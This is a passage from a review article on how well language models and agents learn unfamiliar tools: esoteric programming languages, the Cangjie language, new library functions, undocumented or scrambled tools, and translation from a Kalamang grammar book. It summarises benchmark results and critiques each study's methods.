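| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made almost no difference, so knowing about the strategy was not enough. The weaker agents often tried to follow the advice but wrote generators that produced incorrect code. Opus scored 64 on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98. With the helper code, Sonnet matched that score on Brainfuck and beat it on Befunge-98, while Haiku still solved very few problems.

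The Brainfuck helper code included functions for arithmetic and for printing numbers, which are the difficult parts of many of the problems. An agent with those functions mostly needs to call them in the right order, which it has practised extensively in Python.

The Befunge-98 result is more surprising. The only code file the appendix lists for that language is a simulator, a Python program that runs Befunge code. The agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter, yet GPT-5.4 mini went from 11 solved problems to 64. The agent may have found Befunge's rules easier to follow in the simulator's source code, which states them precisely in a familiar language, than in the reference card. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

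The researchers also capped the number of times an agent could run its programs on each problem at 3, 5, 15 or 30. Opus solved more problems in both languages as the cap rose. Sonnet improved on Befunge-98 but not on Brainfuck, and Haiku stayed near the bottom at every cap. Opus solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet, because each new problem took few tokens once it had a working library, so longer answers don't explain its lead.

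An agent that can't build a working generator gains little from advice or extra testing. This makes it risky to judge a model's ability with a new tool from a few attempts without feedback. Haiku and GPT-5.4 both scored in single digits on Brainfuck under some conditions, but only one of them achieved a nearly perfect score when given a workspace.

### Did the agents learn the new languages?

The agents did come to use the languages correctly. An agent had to understand the target language to write a working generator, because a wrong belief about what `]` does would spoil every program the generator produced. The agents found and corrected such mistakes by running code. They also chose methods to suit the language, as Opus did with the rotation problem.

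The models also improved at writing the languages directly. Without a generator, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems in the workspace, compared with at most five in the earlier study. In Shakespeare, it solved all 80 with little use of generators. These results are hard to explain by Python skill alone.

Still, the agents solved most of the Brainfuck problems by turning them into Python problems. The reference card explains Brainfuck's eight commands in a short table and gives patterns for emptying, copying and adding cells. Once an agent gets these right, carrying digits, comparing numbers and sorting lists are ordinary programming. Writing a program that translates one language into another is a standard exercise in computer science courses, so the models must have seen many examples of that too.

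The ablation suggests that translation accounted for more than half of the strongest agents' success on Brainfuck. In Chollet's formula, their knowledge of Python is one of the priors, so the score overstates how efficiently they acquired a new skill. But a good human programmer would probably also write a generator, and few people would consider that a failing. Recognising that an unfamiliar problem can be turned into a familiar one is a large part of intelligent behaviour.

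The distinction matters to an employer when the job limits what the agent can do. The trick works if the agent can run its code freely and nobody minds what the result looks like. The benchmark gives full marks even to a 24,500-character program that adds two numbers. A company whose staff have to read and maintain code in an in-house language would need an agent that can write the language well itself, and the score of 29 out of 80 is a better guide to that ability than the score of 79.

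### Rare, or just hard?

Both studies attribute the models' difficulties to unfamiliarity, but esoteric languages are also hard by design. Even people who have read a lot of Brainfuck find it harder than Python. Sharma and Chopra partly accept this. They list two reasons why the benchmark is hard for models and call the deliberately exotic syntax the more important one.

An appendix nevertheless argues that difficulty alone can't explain the low scores, since AI systems have won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved on published algorithms, both of which are harder than adding two numbers. This doesn't answer the objection, because those achievements show that models can handle difficult ideas, whereas Brainfuck makes easy ideas difficult to write down. The appendix's comparison with Rust is more relevant, since models do well in Rust even though their training data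 contains less of it than of Python. But Rust, unlike Brainfuck, is a practical language with a large community.

If rarity were the main problem, the six agents should score lowest in the rarest languages. The table compares two measures of rarity with the agents' average score.

| Language | Tagged GitHub repositories | Python repositories for each one | Python files for each one, approximate | Average agent score |
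|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 338 | 100,000 | 35.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 5,477 | 1,000,000 | 83.5% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 7,960 | 1,000,000 | 47.5% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 62,236 | 10,000,000 | 48.1% |

Brainfuck is the most common of the four languages by either measure, and the agents did worst in it. Four languages are too few to establish a trend, but among these, a language's design seems to matter more than its rarity.

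The March paper claims to find a pattern in the types of error. Models wrote valid but incorrect programs in the "relatively-scarce" languages, Brainfuck and Befunge-98, and mostly invalid ones in the "deeper-scarce" group, which includes Whitespace. But by the paper's count, Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, so the grouping matches the errors better than it matches the repository counts.

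The counts are rough. Sharma and Chopra looked up how many GitHub repositories carry each language's topic tag. Tagging is optional, and they assume without evidence that people skip it equally often in every language. A repository tagged "Brainfuck" might hold an interpreter written in C and very little Brainfuck, and one tagged "whitespace" might have nothing to do with the language of that name. The counts also leave out wikis, forums and puzzle sites, where hobbyists are likely to share short programs.

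Sharma and colleagues instead counted files by extension in an open code corpus. By that measure, Brainfuck is about 100,000 times rarer than Python, rather than 338 times. Both methods show that the languages are rare, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Neither can show what was in a closed model's training data.

### No comparison with people

Neither study measured how well people do. For the March paper, one author wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the interpreter and the documentation that the models received. The paper presents this as evidence that the documentation was sufficient. But the author could keep running and correcting each program, while the models had at most six attempts. The paper also doesn't report how long the solutions took or why some problems have none.

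A programmer who had never seen Brainfuck might well score zero on a first attempt without running any code, so low scores under those conditions can't show that models reason worse than people. To make that comparison, testers would have to give people the same documentation, number of attempts and tools as the models. The comparison matters less for the agents' results, because 319 out of 320 is impressive whatever a person would score.

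### Public languages and public tests

Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace and Shakespeare have all been public for over 20 years, so the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of them, and probably some programs. Both studies therefore test whether a model can become competent in a language it has seen described but rarely had to write, which is not quite the same as learning a new tool.

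The problems are also public. The June paper calls its tests private, but they come from a dataset the researchers had already released, test cases included. That release probably didn't help the agents in the study, since developers had released or trained most of the underlying models before the benchmark appeared. It's a bigger concern for any model trained since. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems in November 2026 and more every six months.

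New problems would prevent item contamination, but the models would still know the languages from their training. GPT-5.4's nearly perfect score also leaves little room for stronger agents to do better in the four languages. Both papers suggest constructing a new language as the next step. The March paper adds that researchers could keep the new language's syntax as complex as an existing language's and vary how much of it a model sees in training, which would separate the effects of rarity and difficulty.

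## New languages, libraries and tools: with a manual and without one

Esoteric languages are rare but not new. To test a model on something closer to a completely unfamiliar tool, researchers can choose a language or function that appeared too recently for the model to have seen much of it, or take an ordinary tool and hide its names and documentation. In some of these tests the model gets a manual, while in others it has to try the tool out or copy how someone else used it.

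### The nearest known interface

When a model meets an interface it has never seen, it tends to write code for the most similar one it knows. Microsoft's *When the model has never seen your code* (2026), an advice article for developers, calls this the closest-match trap. Its invented example is Contoso Identity, an in-house login library that programs use by proving who they are with certificates. Many public login libraries instead use the OAuth standard, in which a program presents a client ID and a "scope", a list of the permissions it wants.

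A model that has to open a session with Contoso Identity might write this:

`SessionManager.create({clientId: "billing", scope: "read"})`

The library actually needs this:

`SessionManager.create({serviceId: "billing", targetService: "payments", certPath: "billing.pem"})`

The first line has the right class and method because the model can copy them from the prompt or nearby files. Its fields would look normal in an OAuth library, so a reviewer who didn't know Contoso Identity could easily miss the mistake.

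Microsoft recommends telling the model what the library is and what it is not (in this case, "NOT OAuth"). Its article notes that most in-house software is built on public technology such as SQL, so developers only need to explain the differences. Microsoft also recommends error messages that list the required fields, because a model that sees only "Invalid configuration" keeps trying variations of the same wrong pattern.

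The article reports practical experience but no measurements, so it can't show how often the error happens. In Agent-Diff, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the error with Box's new Hubs.

### A new language with its documentation

Huawei first released Cangjie, a general-purpose programming language, in June 2024, and there is little public code in it. Its compiler checks that every value has the right type before a program runs, so nearly correct code often fails at once. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Cangjie to compare ways of supplying a model with knowledge it lacks.

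Their benchmark, Cangjie-bench, has three parts. The model writes programs for 155 problems adapted from HumanEval, translates 165 Java functions into Cangjie, and repairs 32 Cangjie programs that each contain one bug. A solution counts only if it passes a set of private tests.

The researchers tested three large models under four conditions. In the first, the model had no help. In the second, it wrote up to five search queries and received matching passages from the official documentation before writing its program. In the third, it could search again for up to five rounds. In the fourth, it worked as an agent for up to 15 turns. The agent could browse the documentation's table of contents, search the text, look up a type, run code, and check a solution against public tests.

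| Help available | Qwen3-Max, new programs | Qwen3-Max, translation | Claude Sonnet 4.5, new programs | Claude Sonnet 4.5, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 0% | 45.2% | 33.9% |
| One round of searches | 46.5% | 23.0% | 59.4% | 36.4% |
| Up to five rounds | 52.9% | 40.6% | 65.8% | 57.6% |
| Agent | 73.6% | 72.1% | 81.9% | 76.4% |

The third model, DeepSeek-V3.2, went from 3.2% to 63.2% on new programs and from zero to 64.2% on translation.

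In one successful run, the Qwen3-Max agent first searched for how to split a string and convert text to a number. It asked for a page that didn't exist, used the table of contents to find the right one, and tested the number conversion separately. Its first complete function failed because it mishandled a type that can hold either a value or nothing. A later version failed because it lacked an import line. The agent looked up both problems and passed the tests on its twelfth turn.

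An ablation shows that the agent needed both the documentation and the feedback. Qwen3-Max's score on new programs fell from 73.6% to 53.6% without the search tool, and to the same level when the researchers removed its ability to run and submit code. Without that ability, the agent scored barely higher than repeated searching did. Shen and colleagues conclude that a model can't master an unfamiliar language by reading alone. However, an agent that can submit a program, see it fail and try again also has more chances to succeed, so the gain of about 20 points from running and submitting code combines learning the language with correcting ordinary mistakes.

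The researchers also compared the agents with small models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, to adapt them to Cangjie. A fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 34.8% of the new-program problems. A fine-tuned Qwen2-7B solved 61.2% of the translation problems, more than any of the three large models solved with repeated searching. The paper presents the agents' higher scores as evidence that agents outperform fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models were much smaller and older than the models acting as agents. A fair comparison would use both methods on the same model.

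Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 45.2% with no help also complicates a test of learning. The model was released more than a year after the language, so it may have seen some Cangjie in training. It may also have guessed well, because `func`, `let` and `HashSet<Int64>` all look like code in better-known languages. The gain from 45.2% to 81.9% is better evidence of what the model learned during the session than the final score.

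In the repair task, every model fixed more than half the programs without help, even though Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 could write almost nothing in Cangjie from scratch. Repair is easier because each program has only one error. Each buggy program also compiles, so it shows the model what valid Cangjie looks like.

### New functions in familiar libraries

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, tested more directly how much examples help. They looked at new functions in Python libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. Their automated procedure finds functions that a particular model can't use without help:

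1. It compares the last version of a library released by 1 December 2023 with the newest version, and lists functions that are new or take different arguments.
2. It collects information about each function and has GPT-5-mini write tasks that require it.
3. The model being tested tries each task three times without the information. The task stays in the benchmark only if all three attempts fail.
4. GPT-5-mini tries the task with all the information, to weed out tasks that are impossible.

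The main set has 1,670 tasks covering 856 functions, all chosen because Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed them. Three failures don't prove that a function was absent from the training data. The model may have seen it a few times without learning to use it, or may have failed for another reason.

One of the new functions, `kaiser_sinc_filter1d`, makes a filter that removes high frequencies from a signal. The task describes the filter and supplies some surrounding code, but doesn't name the function. The model must fill in the missing lines, and it passes if the program runs and calls the right function the same way the reference solution does.

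The researchers gave the model different pieces of information about the function and compared its scores.

| Information supplied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Full name, including where it is in the library, and its arguments | 43.0% |
| The function's own source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and arguments | 69.5% |
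| All of the above | 71.4% |

To find out why examples helped most, the researchers sorted the failures into six types: wrong function, wrong import, invalid Python, wrong arguments, unsuitable input data, and errors in the surrounding code. With no information, the model failed to use the right function in 83.1% of tasks. This category includes invented functions, known functions that don't fit, and attempts to do the job without the library function, so it's broader than the closest-match error.

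Supplying the function's name reduced these failures to 41.9%. Adding details of the arguments then reduced argument errors from 19.4% to 6.6%. Examples reduced both kinds of error further, because one line of working code shows which function to call and which arguments to pass.

The score for explanations may be very low partly because they leave out the function's name. The paper's abridged sample describes the mathematics of the filter but doesn't name the function. A model can understand exactly what a function does and still fail if it has to guess its name.

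The examples may also have had an unfair advantage, because GPT-5-mini used them when it wrote the tasks. The filter task requires a cutoff of 0.25, a half-width of 0.05 and a size of 101. One supplied example has the same values except for a half-width of 0.02, so the model could copy the call and change one number. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with examples that had not been used to write the tasks, scores fell, but examples still helped most. Even so, adapting an example in the prompt is a modest kind of learning. It resembles pattern retrieval, but the pattern comes from the prompt instead of the training data.

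Examples alone were less adequate when a known function had changed. Adding the function's name and arguments to the examples raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions with changed arguments, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for completely new functions. An example might not use the changed argument, so a model that has learned the old version could still get it wrong.

Having to search for the information made the tasks harder. When a search tool supplied the five best-matching passages about functions in the same field, the score with all types of information fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. The search often missed the right function, but the score still fell by 6.4 points on 960 tasks where it found the function under all four conditions compared. The search may have returned only part of the information, or the other passages may have distracted the model. Extra manuals also lowered some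 scores in Agent-Diff.

The study's fine-tuning experiment suggests that models can get better at using documentation with practice. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on tasks involving some of the functions, then tested it on 348 tasks involving others. With full information, its score rose from 71.3% to 82.8%, and a training method that also taught it to deal with irrelevant documents raised it to 85.3%. Without the information, both versions scored under 3%, so the training had taught the model very little about the new functions themselves.

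This complicates any test that supplies a manual. A model may know nothing about the tool but have had a lot of practice applying API documentation to Python tasks. A developer could reasonably count this useful practice as part of learning ability, but it may not help with a tool that has very different instructions.

All six models in the study are small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and developers have since replaced most of them with much stronger ones. Examples helped all six more than names and arguments did, by between 17.9 and 25.3 points on the tasks they shared, but these results don't show how much a leading model would need the examples.

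### Copying someone else's calls

A tool without a manual may still have records of how people or programs have used it. *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty, 2025) tested whether an agent could learn from such records alone.

They used three existing benchmarks. WorkBench involves office software, τ-Bench involves customer service for an online shop, and CRMArena involves a company's customer records. The researchers removed the documentation but kept the functions' descriptive names, such as `email.reply_email`. Instead, the agents received 5 to 35 recorded calls of each function, each with its task and the steps that preceded it. The recordings came from successful runs by agents that had the documentation.

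The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3-mini with five recorded calls per function.

| What the agent received | WorkBench | τ-Bench | CRMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls | 41.5% | 48.5% | 69.2% |
| A manual that o3-mini wrote from the calls | 28.9% | 10.4% | 52.3% |
| The same manual with the calls attached | 32.6% | 41.0% | 60.5% |
| Original documentation | 24.2% | 78.6% | 72.1% |

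The agent did better with the calls than with a manual written from them. The most common problem was filling in the functions' arguments, and the manuals often left out the necessary details.

The clearest case is the order number in τ-Bench, which half of the 14 functions require. None of the generated manuals mentioned that it has to start with "#". If an agent leaves out the symbol, the only feedback is the message "Order not found", which suggests that the number itself is wrong rather than its format.

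The researchers then let agents practise on training tasks while another model criticised their calls and summarised the lessons. Some of the criticism marked correct uses of "#" as mistakes, and in two of the three trials the resulting guidelines told the agent to remove it. The average success rate with the guidelines was 10%. When the researchers added a reminder in capital letters that the symbol was mandatory, the rate rose to 49%. Microsoft's lesson about error messages applies here too, since an agent can hardly learn a rule from misleading feedback.

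On WorkBench, the recorded calls worked better than the original documentation. This may be weaker evidence for learning from examples than it looks, because many tasks in the benchmarks follow the same formats, as Patel and colleagues warn. An agent that has to cancel an order can succeed by copying a recorded cancellation and replacing the details, without learning what else the function can do.

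More recordings rarely helped. On WorkBench, o3-mini scored 41.5% with five recorded calls per function and 40.3% with 35. On the other two benchmarks, many scores with more recordings were zero because the prompt was too long for the model. Developers have since replaced all three commercial models tested (o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), so the prompt limit in particular is out of date. A newer model could still lose a small but essential detail in a summary.

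### Tools with no documentation

An agent with neither a manual nor useful records has to experiment. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on tools with missing or minimal descriptions.

The first environment uses simple functions, such as one that fetches the weather or computes the area of a polygon. The researchers replaced the functions' names and removed some or all of the documentation. In one version, the agent received a description of each function but no information about its arguments. Both models scored zero because they kept calling the functions without arguments, which was a natural first attempt but one they did not correct.

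The researchers then added ToolObserver, a procedure in which a second model reads the record of calls and replies after each attempt and rewrites the documentation for the next one, without seeing the correct answer. This raised GPT-5's score from zero to 86%, compared with 95% with the original documentation. With neither descriptions nor argument names, GPT-5 reached 80%. The procedure usually took about three rounds.

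So GPT-5 could learn the functions from a few failed calls when the harness made it stop and write down what it had found. Its initial score of zero mostly shows that it didn't do this unprompted, so that score would be a poor estimate of what the model could learn, much like GPT-5.4's first scores in Brainfuck.

The second environment is chess. On each turn, the agent picks one of several chess engines to play the move. The engines look the same to the agent. In one version, they differ in playing strength, with Elo ratings of 1200, 1800 and 2400. In the other, each engine specialises in one phase of the game.

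| Information available to GPT-5 | Best engine chosen, by strength | Elo rating | Best engine chosen, by phase | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 1572 | 23.5% | 728 |
| Documentation written by ToolObserver | 29.1% | 1756 | 40.1% | 1020 |
| Correct documentation | 100% | 2341 | 64.4% | 1411 |

With correct documentation, GPT-5 always picked the strongest engine. After learning from 200 training examples, it did so only 29.1% of the time, no better than choosing among the three at random. The researchers point out that an 1800-rated engine is good enough to beat weak opponents, so this measure is rather strict. But the agent also played far below the level it reached with the documentation.

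Learning which engine is strongest differs from learning a function's arguments. A failed function call produces an error immediately, while a bad move may not lose the game until much later, and a weak engine sometimes plays good moves. A person would probably need careful records of many games to tell the engines apart. The low score therefore reflects difficulty inferring causes from noisy results as much as difficulty using new tools.

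In the third environment, agents answered difficult research questions with search tools that each covered a different part of a document collection. GPT-5 answered 18.1% correctly with undocumented tools, 21.9% with ToolObserver's documentation and 22.5% with the correct documentation. Even the correct documentation helped only a little, so the main difficulty must have been the questions.

### Tools without names

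*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) hides more from agents than any of the other tests. It puts them in a simulated computer with 28 tools for jobs such as listing a folder or checking a network connection. In the ordinary version, the tools have descriptive names. In the scrambled version, a tool might be called `fn_efc8`, its arguments have names such as `arg_0`, and the labels in its output are codes. The words for success and failure are also random.

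The agent's goals remain in plain English, for example to find a damaged log file and submit its ID. A call with the wrong arguments produces an error that lists the expected arguments and their types. Each episode consists of five tasks in a row, so the agent can reuse what it has learned about the tools. The agent gets up to 100 steps per task, and the episode counts as complete only if the agent solves all five.

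The researchers also tested three complications. With drift, a quarter of the tools swap names between tasks. With random failures, 15% of valid calls return a timeout message. With time windows, the agent has to finish some tasks within ten actions of a certain command. Each model attempted 20 episodes in each condition.

| Model | Ordinary names | Scrambled | Scrambled, with drift | Scrambled, with all three complications |
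|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 15 models | 93% | 32% | 23% | 3% |

Toh and colleagues conclude that most of the models depend heavily on names. The first two columns are a good comparison because they use the same tasks and tools, and eight of the 15 models fell from at least 60% to zero or 5%. Three models still completed every scrambled episode, but they needed roughly three to four and a half times as many actions as with ordinary names. Some extra actions are unavoidable, since even a perfect agent has to try the tools to find out what they do.

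GPT-5.4's 10% here seems to reflect its tendency to stop early as well as its ability to learn. In every failed episode, it ended the session before running out of steps. It solved 2.05 of the five tasks on average, so it could work out at least some of the tools. It also did far better in esoteric languages once it had a workspace.

The name changes test whether an agent can update what it has learned. Suppose tools A, B and C respectively read files, list folders and check connections. The names are then swapped so that B reads files, C lists folders and A checks connections. An agent that needs to read a file calls A and gets a connection check. C used to check connections, so the agent tries C next and gets a folder listing. B used to list folders, so it tries B and finds the file reader.

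The researchers call this cycle tracing. In the benchmark, seven tools change places in one cycle, so finding a tool takes at most six extra calls if the agent already knew all the old names. Each task needs four of the 28 tools. The chance that at least one of them has moved is:

**1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4) = 1 − 5,985 / 20,475 ≈ 0.71**

Here C(28, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from 28, and C(21, 4) is the number of ways to choose them from the 21 that didn't move. Multiplying 0.71 by six extra calls gives an average of about 4.25 extra calls per task.

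Across successful episodes, drift raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's total from 80.8 actions to 152.4 and Claude Sonnet 5's from 115.8 to 193.6. Each episode has four rounds of name changes, so drift added about 18 or 19 actions per round. The agents spent most of these searching through the tools for the right one. They also went back to names that no longer worked, though some of these calls are unavoidable because an agent can discover that a name has changed only by trying the old one.

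The comparison with 4.25 calls is somewhat unfair, because that figure assumes the agent has already identified every tool. By the end of the first task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had got about 21 of the 28 tools to work and Claude Sonnet 5 about 22. Neither ever identified all 28 before the first change. An agent that hasn't identified every tool may reach one it doesn't recognise while tracing the cycle, and lose track. Identifying all the tools in advance would take 47 calls, which an agent has little reason to make if it doesn't know that the names will change. Still, the same kind of swap happens four times, and the agents generally failed to notice the pattern.

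Encouraging the models to reason for longer raised completion rates, but mainly by letting them search more. When the harness let agents store what they had learned about each tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate with all three complications rose from 20% to 50%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 made outdated calls slightly more often under drift, perhaps because its notes still contained old names.

### What stays familiar in each test

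None of these tests makes everything unfamiliar, and a good score can depend on whatever the test leaves in place.

| Study | What is new or hidden | What remains familiar | Strongest or newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | A programming language | The problems, and syntax shared with other languages | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Functions in a library | Python and usually the rest of the library | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
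| Patel and colleagues | Documentation | Descriptive function names and office or shop tasks | o3-mini, GPT-4o |
| Hallinan and colleagues | Documentation and, in some tests, function names | Common kinds of function, chess and web search | GPT-5 |
| Toh and colleagues | Names of tools, arguments and outputs | What the tools do and what the tasks require | Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash |

Cangjie-bench reuses the HumanEval problems, for which Python solutions have been public since 2021, so a model's failures probably come from difficulty with the Cangjie language rather than with solving the problems. But usable programming languages tend to resemble each other. The more Cangjie resembles Java or Swift, the further a model can get by writing code as it would in those languages and fixing whatever the compiler rejects.

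A scrambled tool's name doesn't help the agent recall what the tool does. Once the agent sees a list of files in the output, though, it can recognise an ordinary folder lister. The agent only has to work out which familiar tool it has, which is easier than learning a tool that works on unfamiliar principles. An in-house product with its own concepts could be harder to use even if all its functions had sensible names.

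Tests without documentation also require the agent to decide what to try. An agent can fail because it explores badly, stops too early or doesn't keep notes, even if it would have used the tool well after reading two sentences about it. In the clearest example, GPT-5 chose the strongest chess engine about as often as chance until it had the correct description, then chose it every time.

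## Learning from a supplied text: a grammar book and invented rules

A model that reads the manual for a new software tool can fill gaps with what it knows about other software. It has less relevant knowledge to use when the text describes a language that hardly appears online or rules invented for the test.

### Translating from one grammar book

Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark released in 2023, asks models to translate between English and Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* explains that Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and is essentially absent from training corpora. It also has no close relative with many speakers. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the benchmark supplies a Kalamang grammar, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations.

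The scoring method, chrF, compares a translation with a reference translation by looking at runs of one to six characters:

**chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)**

*P* is the share of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the translation, each averaged over the six lengths. Suppose the reference is "She walked" and a model writes "She walk". Every run in the translation is also in the reference, so *P* = 1, while *R* is about 0.67. The score is about 72, even though the model got the grammar wrong.

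*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the original results for translation into Kalamang. The best model scored 45.8, and a person who studied the same material scored 57.0. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take the whole book in its prompt, scored 59.1.

The human translator was Garrett Tanzer, the benchmark's first author. He spent over ten hours reading the grammar, then translated over several weeks with the example sentences and the internet for reference. Gemini's two-point lead over him is too small to mean much. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the standard deviation of its score was about three points.

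Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, raise other problems with the comparison. The test had only 50 sentences in each direction, most of them short and easy, and Tanzer may have learned from the test sentences as he worked through them.

### Explanations and examples

Aycock and colleagues wanted to know which part of the book had helped the models. They separated its example sentences and translated words from the rest of the text, which mainly explains how the language works. The explanations are more than four times as long as the examples.

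The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The scores use chrF++, a version of chrF that takes word order into account, so they aren't comparable with the earlier scores.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples in a tidier format | 33.7 | 32.8 |
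| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples produced nearly all of the gain. Adding the explanations made no real difference to translation into English. Using the whole book raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points over the plain examples, but by only 0.7 over the tidier examples.

When the model had nothing else, the explanations doubled its score. It may have learned some rules from them, but they also give the meanings of many Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues found that scores rose in line with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. This suggests that vocabulary accounts for most of the improvement, though the correlation doesn't rule out a contribution from the rules.

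The researchers also trained NLLB, a small translation model, on the book's example sentences. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, although it did worse when translating into English. NLLB never received the book's explanations, so a score of 34 on this test is not evidence that a model has understood them.

A model's improvement after reading a manual need not come from understanding its rules. If a grammar book translates "The dog ate the fish", a model can translate "The dog ate the rice" by replacing one word, without knowing where the language puts its verbs. It needs that knowledge when no example is close enough to copy. In Liu and colleagues' tests with new Python functions, usage examples similarly helped far more than explanations.

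Later studies mostly support this finding. Shaw and colleagues cite a study of 16 languages in which GPT-4 Turbo usually translated better with only a dictionary and the examples than with the full grammar book. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) describes another study in which grammatical information didn't help and prompting the model to reason step by step made the translations worse.

Models may fail to benefit from grammar books partly because of how the books are written. Aycock and colleagues point out that the Kalamang grammar is meant to describe the language for linguists, not to teach it. Shaw and colleagues tested this with Kanuri, which has millions of speakers but little text online. A linguist who didn't know Kanuri translated 102 sentences using a 373-page grammar and a dictionary, and scored 19.3 on chrF. GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the same materials and 19.2 with only the dictionary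 and the grammar's example sentences. One linguist is a very small sample, but if a trained reader gets so little from a grammar, a model's failure to benefit from one is weaker evidence about its ability to learn.

### Invented grammars

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) found better evidence that models can apply grammatical rules. They invented pairs of languages and gave the models the rules and vocabulary, but no translated sentences to copy. They counted a translation only if it was exactly right.

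One of the paper's sample rules works like this, with English and Japanese standing in for the invented languages:

**VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩**

The rule for verb phrases puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese, so "open the box" becomes *hako wo akemasu*, in which *hako* means "box" and *akemasu* means "open".

GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Word order made almost no difference to its performance, even when the new language put the object first and the subject last, an order found in under 1% of the world's languages. A model that relied on familiar sentence patterns should have struggled with that order. But accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the size needed to describe a human language. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing a word and leaving one untranslated.

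GPT-5 also did worse as the new language's script became less common, although the grammatical task was no harder. It did best with the Latin alphabet, worse with Cyrillic, worse still with Hebrew, and very badly with Hebrew that included vowel marks. This may be partly because models split unusual scripts into more tokens, a problem that also affects the respelled linguistics puzzles.

Models can also practise learning from a supplied text. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained small models to translate using dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar, with the chrF score as the reward. They tested the models on five languages not in the training set. The average score for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B rose from 18 to 27, whereas training it to reproduce correct translations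 lowered the average to 9.

The experiment doesn't show whether the model got better at using the rules or the examples. But as in Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, practice at using supplied information raised scores on material outside the training set.

### CL-bench: invented laws, games and manuals

In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues extended the idea well beyond languages with CL-bench. The benchmark has 500 texts, which they call contexts, with 1,899 tasks and 31,607 grading criteria. The texts average about 10,000 tokens, and experts spent about 20 hours on each text and its tasks.

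The benchmark has four categories of new knowledge. The last column shows the score of GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested.

| Category | Example | Number of tasks | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Decide a case under the laws of a fictional country | 663 | 25.3% |
| Rule systems | Play a newly invented game | 566 | 23.7% |
| Procedures | Fix a fault using a new product's manual | 471 | 23.8% |
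| Discovery and simulation | Work out a pattern from experimental data | 199 | 18.1% |

The experts used three methods to keep the answers out of the training data. They invented material, such as a programming language with its own syntax. They altered real material, for example by changing a scientific definition or a historical event. They also used obscure or very recent documents. This method is the weakest because a model may already have seen them.

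As a check, Dou and colleagues gave a model the tasks without the texts, and it solved under 1% of them. This is good evidence against item contamination, but it doesn't show that everything in the texts was new. Nobody can know what a particular contract requires without reading it, even if every clause is standard. One sample criterion requires the production budget of a real film, *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, as given in a supplied source.

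### A small example

Suppose the law of a fictional country has three rules about offers:

1. If the recipient doesn't reply in writing within ten days, the offer becomes a contract.
2. A written refusal ends the offer.
3. A written acceptance ends the offer and counts as a new offer to the other person.

The text gives one example. Dora offers Emil a horse on 1 June, Emil doesn't reply, and they have a contract on 11 June.

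In most real legal systems, silence normally doesn't create a contract and a written acceptance does. The test question is whether Ana and Ben have a contract after Ana offers Ben her boat on 1 March, and the table shows how three systems would answer. The first uses ordinary contract law from its training data. The second copies the example about Dora where it fits and otherwise uses ordinary law. The third applies the new rules.

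| What happens | Date | Ordinary law | Copied example | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben doesn't reply | 12 March | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ben refuses in writing on 5 March | 12 March | No | No | No |
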